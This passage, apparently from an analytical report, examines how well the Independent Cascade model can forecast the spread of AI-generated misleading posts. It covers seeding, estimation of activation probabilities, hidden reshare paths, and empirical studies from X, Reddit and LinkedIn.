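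Akbarpour and colleagues also list cases in which their result fails. One is when people act only after several contacts have done so, because random seeds are then too scattered to convince anybody. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, ran a field experiment in 200 villages in Malawi and found that targeting central farmers was important for spreading a new farming technique, in part because many farmers needed to learn from more than one person. Akbarpour and colleagues had noted that an earlier version of that study found very little spread beyond the first farmers, which would make it a case where, according to their result, even good seeding achieves little.

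Choosing the hub matters more when time is short. If the process stops after one round, the hub can pass the message on only if it is a seed, so missing it greatly reduces the spread. In simulations on Indian village networks, random seeding needed between 3 and 13 extra seeds to match central seeds within one or two rounds. The result also does not apply to stopping a spread, which is what a fact-checker wants. Persuading the hub not to reshare protects the whole network, whereas persuading random contacts hardly helps until it covers most of them. Partial knowledge of the network may be a sensible compromise for planners. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) proposes algorithms that need only a limited number of questions about who is linked to whom and still have nearly the best possible guarantee.

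Two features of social media weaken the result further. The argument about hubs assumes that a hub's contacts can activate it, but links on X run one way, and Węgrzycki and colleagues found that popular accounts very rarely retweet unpopular ones. Akbarpour and colleagues extend their theorem to one-way links, but only in networks where the links are placed at random and no account systematically ignores its followers.

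The other difficulty is that most fake posts probably fall below the threshold, where who publishes them matters very much. In the decoration-tax example, R was about 0.3 and the page's forecast was 57 reshares, while the forecast for an ordinary account with 75 followers would be about 0.43. Matching the page would take around 133 ordinary accounts, which is more than a few. Akbarpour and colleagues would rightly answer that even the best seeds reach a vanishing share of the network here. But on a platform with 500 million accounts, 0.01 per cent is 50,000 reshares, and a fake video with that many would seriously worry an election official.

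### A seed is an account, not a post

Generative AI makes posts easy to produce, but a seed is an account with an audience, and its value in the model comes from its outgoing edges. If the decoration-tax page publishes a second video, it starts a second cascade from the same seed. Full Fact's sample fits this pattern, since it contains dozens of videos from just eight accounts. For the first assumption, then, easily produced content is compatible with a short list of seeds. The fifth assumption covers how the number of posts affects the total.

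A newly created account has no followers, so it has no edges through which to activate anyone. Seeding a thousand such accounts would add a thousand active accounts but no reshares by anyone else. If they follow and reshare one another, the cascade looks larger still, though perhaps no outsider has seen the post. The model therefore predicts that new accounts are almost useless as seeds. However, Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated misleading posts on X tend to come from smaller accounts, which suggests that some of these posts reach people other than through follower links.

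Whether an established account counts as a new seed depends on how it got the story. If a motoring commentator with a million followers sees the video because she follows the page, and reshares it, the model already counts her as a follower who became active. If she gets it from a private group, or downloads it from TikTok and posts it herself, she is a new seed. At the same activation probability of 0.4 per cent, she would cause 4,000 direct reshares and about 5,700 in all, a hundred times the forecast for the original page.

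Paid promotion buys an audience without adding an account. The platform shows the post to people who do not follow the page, in effect giving the page temporary extra edges. If an advertiser pays for the video to appear once to each of 100,000 people, and they reshare at the followers' rate, they produce 400 direct reshares. Strangers may well reshare less often than people who chose to follow the page. A forecaster who doesn't know about the purchase would expect 40 direct reshares from the page's 10,000 followers.

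### Seeds that join while the spread is under way

A seed's late start does not by itself break the model. Kempe and colleagues proved that delaying an account's activation does not change which accounts end up active, because the same edges are live whenever the account activates. If a forecaster knows that a second page will publish the video three days later, the model predicts the same final total as if both pages had started together.

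A forecast that assumes all seeds are fixed at the start can be too low if later seeds are chosen according to how the spread is going. In the four-account network, the best two seeds fixed at the start have an expected spread of 3.02. If A instead starts alone, and someone waits until the cascade has stopped before adding the most useful account that is still inactive, the expected spread is 3.42, because the second seed never goes to an account that A has already activated. The fixed-seed forecast would therefore be 12 per cent too low, even with the right network, probabilities and number of seeds.

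Researchers have studied this kind of seeding from the planner's side. For example, *Algorithms for Online Influencer Marketing* (Lagrée, Cappé and colleagues, 2018) describes how a planner can choose seeds one after another from a small set of influencers during a campaign. An outside forecaster has to guess those choices, and in a disinformation case several people who have never spoken to each other may be making them.

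In the generalised model that Požar and Krész describe, each account is a seed only with some probability, so such guesses can be included. Guessing that the motoring commentator has a 1 per cent chance of posting the video on her own account adds about 57 expected reshares, as many as the original page, and so doubles the forecast. In the model, her decision is also independent of everything else, although in practice she is much more likely to come across a video that is already spreading.

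## Estimating activation probabilities

The 0.4 per cent in the forecasts above came from the decoration-tax page's 40 direct reshares, so nobody could have calculated it before the video spread. Yet the second assumption requires a forecaster to know such a probability in advance for every link. The figure is also imprecise. If the page published the same video many times to 10,000 similar followers, chance alone would typically move the number of direct reshares up or down by about six, or 16 per cent.

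### Seeing and resharing

Two things have to happen before Adam's reshare activates Beth. She has to see it, and then she has to reshare it. The activation probability is the product of two chances:

p = (chance that the follower sees the post) × (chance that a follower who sees it reshares it)

An activation probability p of 0.4 per cent could mean that 20 per cent of followers see the post and 2 per cent of those reshare it, or that 5 per cent see it and 8 per cent of those reshare it. The two cases are identical in the model, but if the platform started showing the post to every follower, and the new viewers reshared it at the same rate as the old ones, p would rise to 2 per cent in the first case and 8 per cent in the second.

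The chance that a user sees a post depends on how the platform ranks posts, how often she opens the app, and how many other accounts compete for her attention. The chance that she shares the post after seeing it depends on her tastes and on the post. The post also affects whether she sees it, because ranking algorithms favour posts that they predict a user will respond to. The Independent Cascade model uses one number per link to represent all of this, so the number can be right only for one kind of post under one set of ranking rules.

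*Modeling Information Propagation with Survival Theory* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Schölkopf, 2013) gives the example of a blog that often repeats stories from a general news site, except when they are about sport. A single probability for that link would be too low for politics and too high for sport. *Learning Asynchronous-Time Information Diffusion Models and its Application to Behavioral Data Analysis* (Saito, Kimura and colleagues, 2012) fits spreading models to real blog data. The Independent Cascade model explained the spread of some topics better, and the linear threshold model explained others better.

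View counts can help to estimate separately the chance that a user who sees a post will repost it. For the misleading posts that Drolsbach and colleagues collected on X, the ratio of reposts to impressions is about 0.07 per cent, but this average includes both followers and non-followers.

### Expectation-maximization on past cascades

Activation probabilities are usually estimated from logs of who reshared which post and when. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that we can see when people act but not whom they heard from. If D follows both B and C and reshares a post after both of them did, either could have activated D.

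Saito and his co-workers look for the probabilities that would make the logged cascades most likely. Their basic method assumes that the cascades unfold in rounds, and it handles each link from B to D as follows:

- If B became active and D was still inactive after the next round, B's attempt failed, which had probability 1 − p(B,D).
- If D became active in the next round, at least one of the accounts that D follows and that had just become active succeeded. With B and C as the candidates, this had probability 1 − (1 − p(B,D)) × (1 − p(C,D)).
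- If B never became active, or D was active already, the cascade contains no information about the link.

Multiplying these probabilities over all accounts and cascades gives the likelihood of the whole log. Usually no formula gives the activation probabilities that maximize it, so the researchers use expectation-maximization (EM), which improves a guess in repeated passes. Each pass uses the current guess to calculate how likely each candidate is to have succeeded, then updates each link's probability to its expected number of successes divided by its number of attempts.

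Suppose the log contains 30 posts. B alone reshared ten of them, and D then reshared four of those. C alone reshared another ten, and D then reshared one. B and C both reshared the last ten in the same round, and D then reshared five. We start by guessing 50 per cent for both the B–D and C–D links. D's chance of resharing a joint post is then 75 per cent, so when D did reshare one, the probability that B's attempt succeeded is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, and the same is true for C. (The two add up to more than 1 because both attempts can succeed.) B has 4 + 5 × 2/3 = 7.33 expected successes in 20 attempts, so its new estimate is 37 per cent. C has 4.33, so its new estimate is 22 per cent. Repeating the calculation with the new estimates until they stop changing gives 42 per cent for B and 10 per cent for C.

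The method needs the complete follower network and reshare log because it uses data on people who did not reshare as much as data on people who did. Since real reshares do not happen in rounds, the 2012 version by Saito and colleagues gives each link a random delay and estimates the typical delay along with the probability.

*Knowledge Discovery from Growing Social Networks*, a project report (Saito, 2009), includes a test on simulated cascades in which every link had the same true activation probability. On a network of 9,481 people from Japanese Wikipedia, with a true value of 1 per cent, the average error was 13.8 per cent of the true value after 20 cascades and 2.1 per cent after 100. On a blog network with a true value of 10 per cent, the errors were 3.6 and 0.6 per cent. Cascades on the blog network were larger, averaging 88 active accounts instead of 8, so each one contained more information.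 These conditions are close to ideal, because the model itself produced the data and the method had to estimate only one number.

### Counting methods

In 2010, Goyal, Bonchi and Lakshmanan proposed methods that take less computation and calculate the probabilities directly from frequencies in the log. One divides the number of posts that D shared after B by the number that B shared. Another splits the credit for each of D's reshares equally among the accounts D follows that had already shared the post. Both need a network and a timestamped log, but not rounds or repeated passes over the log. Saito and colleagues consider this approach efficient but ad hoc because it is not based on a likelihood.

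On the 30 posts above, the three methods give quite different answers:

| Method | B to D | C to D |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation-maximization | 42% | 10% |
| Counting, full credit to each earlier sharer | 45% | 30% |
| Counting, credit split equally | 32.5% | 17.5% |

D followed B 40 per cent of the time when B acted alone and followed C 10 per cent of the time when C acted alone, and EM comes closest to these rates. Full credit triples C's apparent influence because it credits C with a success even when D was following B. Equal splitting moves credit from the stronger account to the weaker one.

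Counting past actions can also forecast spread without activation probabilities. In a later model by Goyal, Bonchi and Lakshmanan, described in *A Data-Based Approach to Social Influence Maximization*, each account gives credit to the accounts that acted before it, with less credit for those that acted longer ago. Those accounts then pass credit back to their own predecessors. The total credit a set of seeds receives is its forecast spread, without any simulation.

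### How much data one link needs

*Finding the Graph of Epidemic Cascades* (Netrapalli and Sanghavi, 2012) also maximizes a likelihood, but first replaces each probability p with θ = −ln(1 − p). The chance that two attempts both fail is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂), which becomes e^(−(θ₁ + θ₂)), so the θ values add up. The likelihood then splits into a separate problem for each account. Each problem is concave, so any locally best answer is also the best overall. To estimate the links into D, the method needs only the activation times of D and of the accounts that might influence D. It also identifies which links matter by dropping those whose estimated θ falls below a cut-off.

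The method always needs more than one cascade. Netrapalli and Sanghavi proved that it reliably finds the accounts that influence D once D has been active enough times, and that this number grows with the square of the number of influencers. An account with 20 real influencers may therefore need about four times as many reshares as one with 10. The guarantee applies when the probabilities on the links into each account add up to less than 1, so that cascades die out fairly quickly. The weaker the weakest link is, the more data the guarantee requires.

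Activation probabilities on social media are very low. If the probability that B activates D is 0.4 per cent, B has to share 250 posts on average before D reshares one because B did. Reducing the standard error to one eighth of the true value takes about 64 such reshares, or 16,000 posts. If B shares ten posts a day, collecting that many takes more than four years.

Estimating each link separately is therefore unrealistic for almost all pairs of accounts, so a forecaster has to pool links. Dividing 40 by 10,000 pools all followers of one page. As a compromise, Saito's report suggests sorting links into groups, for example by whether the receiving account is easily influenced, and estimating one probability per group. This works only if the forecaster knows which group each link belongs to.

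### Probabilities that researchers assume

Many simulations assign activation probabilities by rule instead of estimating them. Goyal and colleagues list three common rules: the same value on every link, such as 1 per cent; a random choice among 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent; and 1 divided by the number of accounts that the receiver follows. Under the last rule, someone who follows 50 accounts has a 2 per cent chance of resharing from each. The probabilities into every account then add up to 1, so the average account causes about one new reshare, whatever the network or post. The rule therefore implicitly assumes that every post is close to the threshold for spreading widely.

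The researchers compared these rules with EM on samples of about 13,000 users of Flixster, where people rate films, and 14,800 users of Flickr, where people share photos and join interest groups. They estimated the probabilities from 80 per cent of the past cascades and tested on the rest. The greedy algorithm chose 50 seeds with each set of probabilities. The seeds chosen with the EM values shared at most six with those chosen under any of the rules on Flixster, and none on Flickr.

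For a forecaster, the test on spread size is more important. On Flixster, the constant probability of 1 per cent worked well only for small cascades. The other two rules nearly always predicted a very large spread, so they were right only for the few cascades that became very large. EM was by far the most accurate overall, although it underestimated the larger cascades.

The test was easier than a real forecast would be because each method received as seeds everyone who had acted before any of their friends, including people who started late. A forecaster would not have that list on the day a fake video appears.

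### A small error can double the forecast

If every account has 200 followers, the earlier formula 1/(1 − R) gives these average cascade sizes:

| Activation probability | Branching factor R | Average active accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| 0.40% | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.45% | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.475% | 0.95 | 20 |

If the forecaster believes that p is 0.4 per cent and it is really 0.45, this error of one eighth in p halves the forecast. Saito's report still had an average error of 13.8 per cent after 20 simulated cascades, slightly more than one eighth. For small errors, the percentage error in the forecast is about R/(1 − R) times the percentage error in p, a factor of 4 at R = 0.8 and 19 at R = 0.95.

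Underestimating p causes a larger error in the predicted size than overestimating it by the same amount. Starting from 0.4 per cent, lowering p by an eighth reduces the average size by 1.7 accounts, but raising it by an eighth adds five. If 0.35 and 0.45 per cent are equally likely, the expected size is 6.7, so a forecast that uses the best guess of 0.4 per cent will be too low on average. If p could be as high as 0.5 per cent, R could be 1, where the formula no longer works.

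Goyal and colleagues changed each EM estimate at random by up to 20 per cent in either direction, which made almost no difference to the forecasts and left 44 of the 50 seeds the same. But they changed each link independently, and independent errors largely cancel out. Over 200 followers, these errors alter R by less than 1 per cent on average. Pooled estimates have an error that all links share, which does not cancel. If people reshare tax scares one eighth more often than they reshared the posts used for the estimate, the estimate for every link is too low.

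Errors in the activation probabilities distort the forecast most when R is near 1. For the decoration-tax video, R was only about 0.3, and raising every probability by one eighth raises the forecast from 57 reshares to 68. An election official cares more about the rare video with an R of 0.9, for which the same error would change the forecast far more.

### Why new AI-generated posts are hard cases

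All the estimation methods need past cascades, and a new post has none. The forecaster has to use a probability estimated from older posts and assume that they are similar enough, although *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* notes that even identical content can differ greatly in popularity. The average spread of earlier AI-generated posts is some guide, but an average over many topics and accounts can easily be off by more than one eighth.

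When a platform deletes an account for deceptive behaviour, the account's posts usually disappear from public view, along with the evidence of who reshared them and who did not. The cascades that researchers can still collect therefore come disproportionately from accounts the platform did not catch, and those accounts may not be typical.

Generators also improve within months. A more convincing voice may raise the chance that a viewer reshares, while a video style that people have learned to recognise may lower it. Full Fact's 45 claims accumulated over about three months, so even complete data on all 45 cascades would produce an estimate that applies to the tools and audience of those months.

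Complete data are rarely available. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, report that Facebook and Instagram give researchers only total cascade sizes, while X, Bluesky, Mastodon and Threads provide more detail but usually hide the path a post took. None of these data show which followers saw a post and ignored it. Without that information, a forecaster can estimate the probability that a follower sees a post multiplied by the probability that they reshare it once seen, but cannot tell which of the two has changed when the product changes.

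Some newer methods can estimate the Independent Cascade model's probabilities from imperfect data. *Learning of networked spreading models from noisy and incomplete data* (2024) does this when activation times are inexact or known for only some accounts. Its method assumes that every cascade starts from one account, so it would not fit a campaign that publishes the same video on several pages at once.

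In *Learning hidden cascades via classification*, Manoharan, Goel and colleagues (2025) estimate activation probabilities when only indirect signs of who is active can be seen. In their insider trading example, a sign would be a profitable trade just before a company announcement. They simulate cascades with different probabilities, train a classifier to tell the simulated signs from the real ones, and choose the probability at which the classifier does worst. A similar method might work for claims that travel through private messages and surface in public comments, but it would need many cascades over a known network of contacts, and nobody has such a network for WhatsApp.

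### Hidden reshare paths

Platforms that do list individual reshares typically attribute all of them to the original poster. If Beth reshares the decoration-tax video after seeing it on Adam's profile, the data link her to the page that first posted it, not to Adam.

The decoration-tax cascade had a forecast of 57 reshares, 40 of them direct. If all 57 were attributed to the page, the estimated activation probability would be 0.57 per cent for the page's followers and zero for everyone else's. These estimates would still forecast the right total for another video from the same page under the same conditions. But if the platform changed its ranking so that twice as many followers saw each post, they would give a forecast of 114 reshares. With the reshares correctly attributed, the model would give the page 80 direct reshares, R would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and the total would be 80/(1 − 0.6)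 = 200.

DeVerna and colleagues measured how much the missing paths affect judgments of who is influential. For each reshare, their method picks a source at random from everyone who had posted or reshared earlier, giving more weight to people with many followers and people who had shared recently. They applied it to 10,000 Twitter cascades from the week before the 2022 US midterm elections and 4,710 Bluesky cascades, with 100 random reconstructions for each of nine weight settings.

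Ranking accounts by the number of reshares credited to them gives different results with the platform's data and with the reconstructed paths. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky and between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter, compared with 1 for identical rankings. Of the Twitter accounts in the top 5 per cent of either ranking, only about a tenth were in the top 5 per cent of both. Most accounts gained a little influence after reconstruction, and the most reshared accounts lost a lot.

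DeVerna and colleagues say their method of reconstructing paths should not be considered more accurate than others, because no platform has published the true paths to check against. But they do show that the reconstructed paths depend on the assumptions used. They also rebuilt about 28,000 Twitter cascades of true and false news stories, which earlier researchers had reconstructed by assuming that people reshare only from accounts they follow. For cascades of more than about 100 accounts, the two reconstructions had fewer than a fifth of their links in common.

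Even with a platform's internal records, the source of a reshare would sometimes be ambiguous. If Beth sees Adam's reshare, clicks through to the page and reshares the post from there, one could reasonably name either Adam or the page as her source. Adam's attempt counts as a success in estimating p(Adam, Beth) only if he is named as the source.

### Similarity and influence

A correct record of who shared after whom does not prove that one person influenced the other. People tend to connect with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily, and similar people often share the same things without any prompting. Two friends who dislike the government may each see the decoration-tax video on TikTok and post it an hour apart. EM would attribute the second post partly to the first friend. In the Flixster data, a user who rated *The King's Speech* after a friend did counts as influenced,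 although the film may have been showing in both their towns.

Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues include a baseline rate at which people act whether or not any contact has acted. They set it to the same value for everyone because estimating it from the data did not improve their results. Their model also lets a contact reduce the chance that someone acts, as when a trendsetter loses interest in a product after seeing ordinary friends buy it. The Independent Cascade model cannot represent this reduction because its activation probabilities cannot be negative.

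The most reliable way to separate influence from similarity is a randomised experiment, which only a platform can run. Suppose the platform shows Adam's reshare to 1,000 of his followers, chosen at random, and hides it from another 1,000. If 20 people in the first group and five in the second share the video, Adam's influence accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the 2 per cent sharing rate that would appear in a log.

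An estimate that mixes similarity with influence may predict reshares of the next video from the same page quite well, because the followers will be just as alike next time, but it will overstate what a platform gains by taking the page down. If a third of the 57 people would have found and shared the video anyway, removing the page in time would prevent 38 reshares.

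## How far AI-generated posts have been measured to spread

None of the main studies of AI-generated posts from 2025 and 2026 measured an activation probability, because none recorded how many followers saw a reshare and then reshared the post themselves. They counted likes, reposts, comments or copies of a picture, mostly for posts already flagged as misleading. These counts may still help show whether AI-generated posts are more infectious than other posts, meaning that their average activation probability across the network is higher.

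### Misleading posts on X

Drolsbach and colleagues studied 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, of which 6,024 (7.3 per cent) were AI-generated. They compared the AI-generated posts with the other misleading posts, not with accurate news.

On average, the AI-generated posts drew more views, likes and reposts, although their authors had fewer followers. The last two rows of the table come from dividing the averages above them.

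| Average per post | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Author's followers | 596,000 | 882,000 |
| Impressions | 2.80 million | 2.00 million |
| Likes | 14,320 | 9,688 |
| Reposts | 1,621 | 1,387 |
| Reposts per 10,000 followers | 27 | 16 |
| Reposts per 10,000 impressions | 5.8 | 6.9 |

AI-generated posts got 73 per cent more reposts per follower but 17 per cent fewer per impression. Neither rate is an activation probability. The AI-generated posts averaged 4.7 impressions per follower, so many views must have come from non-followers or from repeat viewing. The per-follower rate therefore includes reposts by people who don't follow the author. The per-impression rate roughly estimates the chance that someone who sees a post reshares it, but not the chance that a follower sees it.

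A few enormous posts also have a large effect on the averages. Among AI-generated posts, the standard deviation of impressions was about 10 million, more than three times the mean. Drolsbach and colleagues also fitted regressions that control for the author's followers, the topic, the type of media, the month and several other factors. With these controls, AI-generated posts got 15.9 per cent more reposts, 19.3 per cent more likes and 12.3 per cent more impressions than other misleading posts. That works out to only about 3 per cent more reposts per impression, so a viewer seems about as likely to repost an AI-generated post as any other misleading one.

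The format of a post had a larger effect than whether AI made it. Posts with images got 30 per cent more reposts than posts without media, and posts with videos got 46 per cent more. Knowing that the decoration-tax post is a video would therefore probably help a forecaster predict its spread more than knowing only that it is AI-generated.

A language model rated 77 per cent of the AI-generated posts as hard to believe, compared with 62 per cent of the others. The researchers had told the model that every post was flagged as misleading, so a user who didn't know this might have found more of them believable. Even so, the posts rated least believable got more likes and impressions than the rest. Some were probably jokes, since 19 per cent of the AI-generated posts were about entertainment, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

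*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers images and videos on X over a longer period. Its dataset, CONVEX, matches Community Notes written up to January 2026 with the posts they were attached to, giving 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for videos. Some of the notes were never shown publicly, so sometimes the only evidence that a post was misleading is one volunteer's opinion. The paper sorts the posts into real media with a false caption, edited media and AI-generated media.

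Chrysidis and colleagues add up a post's reposts, likes and replies, and count the post as viral if its total is in the top 1 per cent for that month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral images as among all images, which means roughly 1.6 per cent of them went viral, compared with 1 per cent of all images. AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common among viral videos as among all videos. For media with a false caption, the ratios were 0.91 for images and 0.97 for videos. The ratio for AI-generated images is based on small numbers. An average month had about 20 viral images, about five of them AI-generated, when three would have matched their share of the sample. Chrysidis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio jumps from month to month, but it stayed above 1 in most months.

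Total engagement consists mostly of likes. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, the average post got about seven likes per repost, and AI-generated posts got nearly nine. At these rates, if an AI-generated post and another misleading post each got 1,000 reposts, the AI-generated post would get about 8,800 likes and the other about 7,000. The AI-generated post would then rank higher on total engagement even though both were reposted equally often.

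Chrysidis and colleagues also compared the types of engagement. They put reposts, replies and likes on a common scale within each month, added the scores for reposts and replies, and subtracted twice the score for likes. AI-generated posts scored lower on this index than media with false captions, so their engagement consisted more of likes, which do not activate anyone in the Independent Cascade model. Ranked feeds may be one reason, if they show striking pictures to people who like them without reposting or replying.

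### How posts enter the samples

The two X samples include only posts that a volunteer saw, judged misleading and wrote a note on. For the sample of Drolsbach and colleagues, people with differing views also had to rate the note helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research finding that 91 per cent of posts with a proposed note never display one. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), which covers 1.6 million notes on about a million posts, points out that highly visible posts can attract several competing notes, none of which reaches "helpful" status.

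Volunteers can only flag posts they see, so popular posts are more likely to enter these samples. In the earlier example of a hundred fake videos, volunteers who noticed only those with more than 1,000 reshares would flag a single video, and the sample's average would be 9,010 reshares instead of 100. The average of 1,621 reposts likewise covers only AI-generated posts that people noticed, so it cannot show how far a typical one spreads. Most AI-generated posts were probably seen by very few people.

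A comparison of AI-generated posts with other misleading posts would be less biased if volunteers noticed both kinds equally easily, but even a small difference could distort it. Cascade sizes roughly follow a power law, so the average size of the posts above a cut-off is roughly proportional to the cut-off. If AI-generated posts needed 16 per cent more reposts than others before a volunteer noticed them, their average cascade in the sample would be about 16 per cent larger even if the two kinds of post were equally infectious.

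Some evidence suggests that volunteers notice AI-generated posts later. In CONVEX, the median AI-generated image got its first note after 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for an image with a false caption. Other evidence suggests the opposite bias. *Request a Note* (2025) found that posts with media and posts about entertainment are more likely to receive a note, while posts about politics and science are less likely. AI-generated posts contain media more often and are more often about entertainment, so they may need fewer reposts than other posts to enter the sample.

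The notes also reduce a post's further spread. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on X from the spring of 2023 that had at least one proposed note. A note rated helpful appeared on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a comparison from similar posts whose notes never appeared. After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1 per cent fewer new reposts and 13.5 per cent fewer new views than its comparison, or about 38 per cent fewer reposts per new view. This is direct evidence against the assumption that activation probabilities stay fixed during a cascade.

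Notes reduced reposts by only 11.6 per cent over a post's lifetime, because they usually arrive late. *Needs More Ratings* estimates that about 80 per cent of a post's engagement has historically come before the note. Slaughter and colleagues found larger effects when the note was about altered media. In the sample of Drolsbach and colleagues, altered media was listed as a reason for the note on 62 per cent of the AI-generated posts but only 9 per cent of the others. Notes may therefore have reduced reposts more for AI-generated posts. If so, the gap of 15.9 per cent would have been wider without notes.

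Fact-checkers also select which posts to examine. The 112 British cases that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied were seen tens of millions of times, but they stress that the cases are not a random sample. The charity that checked them chooses claims partly because people are sharing them widely, and it drops investigations that prove inconclusive. The share of its fact-checks in which AI was confirmed or suspected rose from 8 to 24 per cent within a year, but this may partly reflect changes in what the fact-checkers chose to investigate. The dataset includes audience figures but does not show how many viewers reshared the posts.

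Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* used random samples instead of flagged posts. In October 2025, the researchers sampled posts on public-interest topics from six platforms in four EU countries, giving more weight to posts with more views, and had professional fact-checkers assess them. AI-generated images or video appeared in 24 per cent of the misleading posts on TikTok, 19 per cent on YouTube and 4.4 per cent on X. The AI-generated misleading posts in the sample had about 34 million views in total. The study is better evidence than the flagged samples of how much AI-generated misinformation people see, but it does not report a resharing rate per viewer.

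### The same picture posted again on Reddit

*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) studies reposts as cascades, which is closer to what the Independent Cascade model describes. It covers 5,660 posts from five Reddit communities, including ones devoted to conspiracy theories, politics and deepfakes, grouped into 1,804 cascades. Posts belong to the same cascade if they share an image address, Reddit records one as a crosspost of the other, or the same author posted both and they look similar. Automatic classifiers labelled the posts as misleading, AI-generated, both or neither.

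| Label | Mean number of posts | Mean depth |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.32 | 1.32 |
| Misleading only | 2.58 | 1.58 |
| AI-generated only | 5.13 | 4.13 |
| Both | 26.96 | 25.96 |

The combination of misleading and AI-generated content appears to be very infectious, and the authors conclude that such content spreads faster and further. But the depths in the table are suspicious. In every row, the depth, which is the length of the longest chain of reposts, is exactly the mean size minus one, as it would be if each post led to exactly one other.

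The pattern comes from how the researchers reconstructed the cascades. When Reddit had no record of a repost's source, they linked it to the previous post in time. Suppose 26 people see a picture in the same original post and each repost it. The true depth is 1, and the structural virality, the average distance between pairs of posts, is about 1.9. The reconstruction would give a depth of 26 and a structural virality of 9.3. Slaughter and colleagues instead used follower lists to rebuild cascades on X. The posts with notes averaged 1,975 reposts, but their longest chains averaged only about 16.

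The sizes do not depend on these links, but a few very large cascades could account for the average of 27, because the averages imply that at most about 60 cascades were both misleading and AI-generated if the four groups include all 1,804. These misleading AI-generated cascades also lasted about 19 months on average, or one new post every three weeks, and rarely left the community where they started. This looks more like people reusing a stock image than a rumour spreading. The method also counts repeated posts by one author as spread, although an account in the Independent Cascade model can become active only once.

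Larger cascades may also be more likely to get both labels by mistake. The misinformation classifier, which works from titles, agreed with human reviewers on 79.5 per cent of 100 titles, and the AI-image classifier was right on 91 per cent of 109 images. If one wrongly flagged title were enough to label a whole cascade, one with 27 posts would be far more likely to get the label than one with two. The study's strongest predictors of large cascades were their counts of flagged posts, which naturally rise with size.

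If we ignore these problems and put the mean sizes into S = 1/(1 − R), we get a branching factor R of 0.96 for images with both labels and 0.61 for images that were only misleading. We still could not calculate an activation probability from R, because Reddit has no follower network.

### The same author with and without AI

In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) compared LinkedIn posts by the same author to help separate the effect of AI from the effect of the account. They collected 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words from June 2025 to February 2026, and used a detector to score each from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. The comparison uses 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors with at least two posts each.

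Each 0.1 increase in a post's AI score was associated with 1.5 per cent more engagement (reactions plus comments). Ten features of the posts accounted for 92.4 per cent of this association. Length accounted for 59.9 per cent, the absence of links for 34.0 per cent, and requests for engagement, such as "comment below" or "repost", for 4.8 per cent. Formatting and sentiment had small effects in the opposite direction. With these features held constant, the remaining association between AI score and engagement was close to zero. AI seems to increase engagement mainly by making posts longer and less likely to contain links, which a human author could also do.

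These were ordinary professional posts, and the heaviest AI users wrote less about politics than the lightest users, so the result may not apply to a fake video of a prime minister. The dataset also had no share counts, so it provides no evidence about resharing. For forecasters, the study is mainly a reason not to assume that AI raises a post's infectiousness by a fixed percentage, because an estimate from AI-generated posts that happened to be long, or to have no links, may not apply to other kinds of AI-generated posts.

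### Fakes that nobody recognises

All of these samples also miss posts that nobody recognised as AI-generated. Drolsbach and colleagues relied on volunteers to mention AI in a note. Chrysidis and colleagues combined keywords in the notes with the judgments of a language model, and 91 per cent of their labels for AI-generated images and 87 per cent of those for AI-generated videos matched a manual check. Such a check can find obviously wrong labels, but it is less useful for fakes that also fool the checker.

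Detection has also become harder. Chrysidis and colleagues ran six automatic detectors on about 21,700 images from CONVEX, and all six found a smaller share of the AI-generated images in late 2025 than in early 2023. The share found by one specialised detector, RINE, fell from 75 to 39 per cent. The rate of false alarms changed little, so the newer images were mostly passing as real. Volunteers increasingly cite chatbots such as Grok and ChatGPT as evidence in their notes, so the labels may have the same weakness.

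If convincing fakes are more infectious than clumsy ones, the measured gap between AI-generated posts and other misleading posts is too small, because the convincing fakes are missing from the AI-generated group and some of them probably raise the average of the comparison group. If people mostly reshare AI-generated posts because they look absurd, the measured gap is too large.

The detector in the LinkedIn study made the opposite error, mistaking human writing for AI writing. It placed 6.56 per cent of posts from 2012 to 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, in its highest category, "AI-generated". Random errors of this kind usually make a real difference between human and AI posts look smaller, because each group includes some posts that belong in the other.

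### From reposts to infectiousness

Even without these biases, 16 per cent more reposts would imply an activation probability less than 16 per cent higher, because the number of reposts grows faster than the probability, especially when the branching factor R is close to 1.

Slaughter and colleagues reconstructed cascades that give a rough value for R. The posts with notes averaged 1,975 reposts, with at most 1,388 at any one distance from the original post. Direct reposts were usually the largest group, so at least 30 per cent of reposts came from later steps, which implies that R is at least about 0.3. This figure covers misleading posts in general and depends on how they reconstructed the reshare paths.

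Producing 15.9 per cent more reposts takes an activation probability 11 per cent higher at R = 0.3, but only 1.4 per cent higher at R = 0.9. The estimate of 11 per cent also assumes that the whole gap comes from the activation probability. If AI-generated posts got their extra views outside the follower network, the rate of reposts per impression is a better guide to that probability. This rate was between 17 per cent lower and 3 per cent higher than for other misleading posts, depending on whether we use the raw averages or the regressions.

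A forecaster might therefore start from the page's earlier misleading videos and adjust the activation probability for the decoration-tax video by between −17 and +11 per cent. This would change the forecast from 57 reshares to between 44 and 66. The adjustment comes from flagged posts on X and may not apply to Facebook, where the page is.

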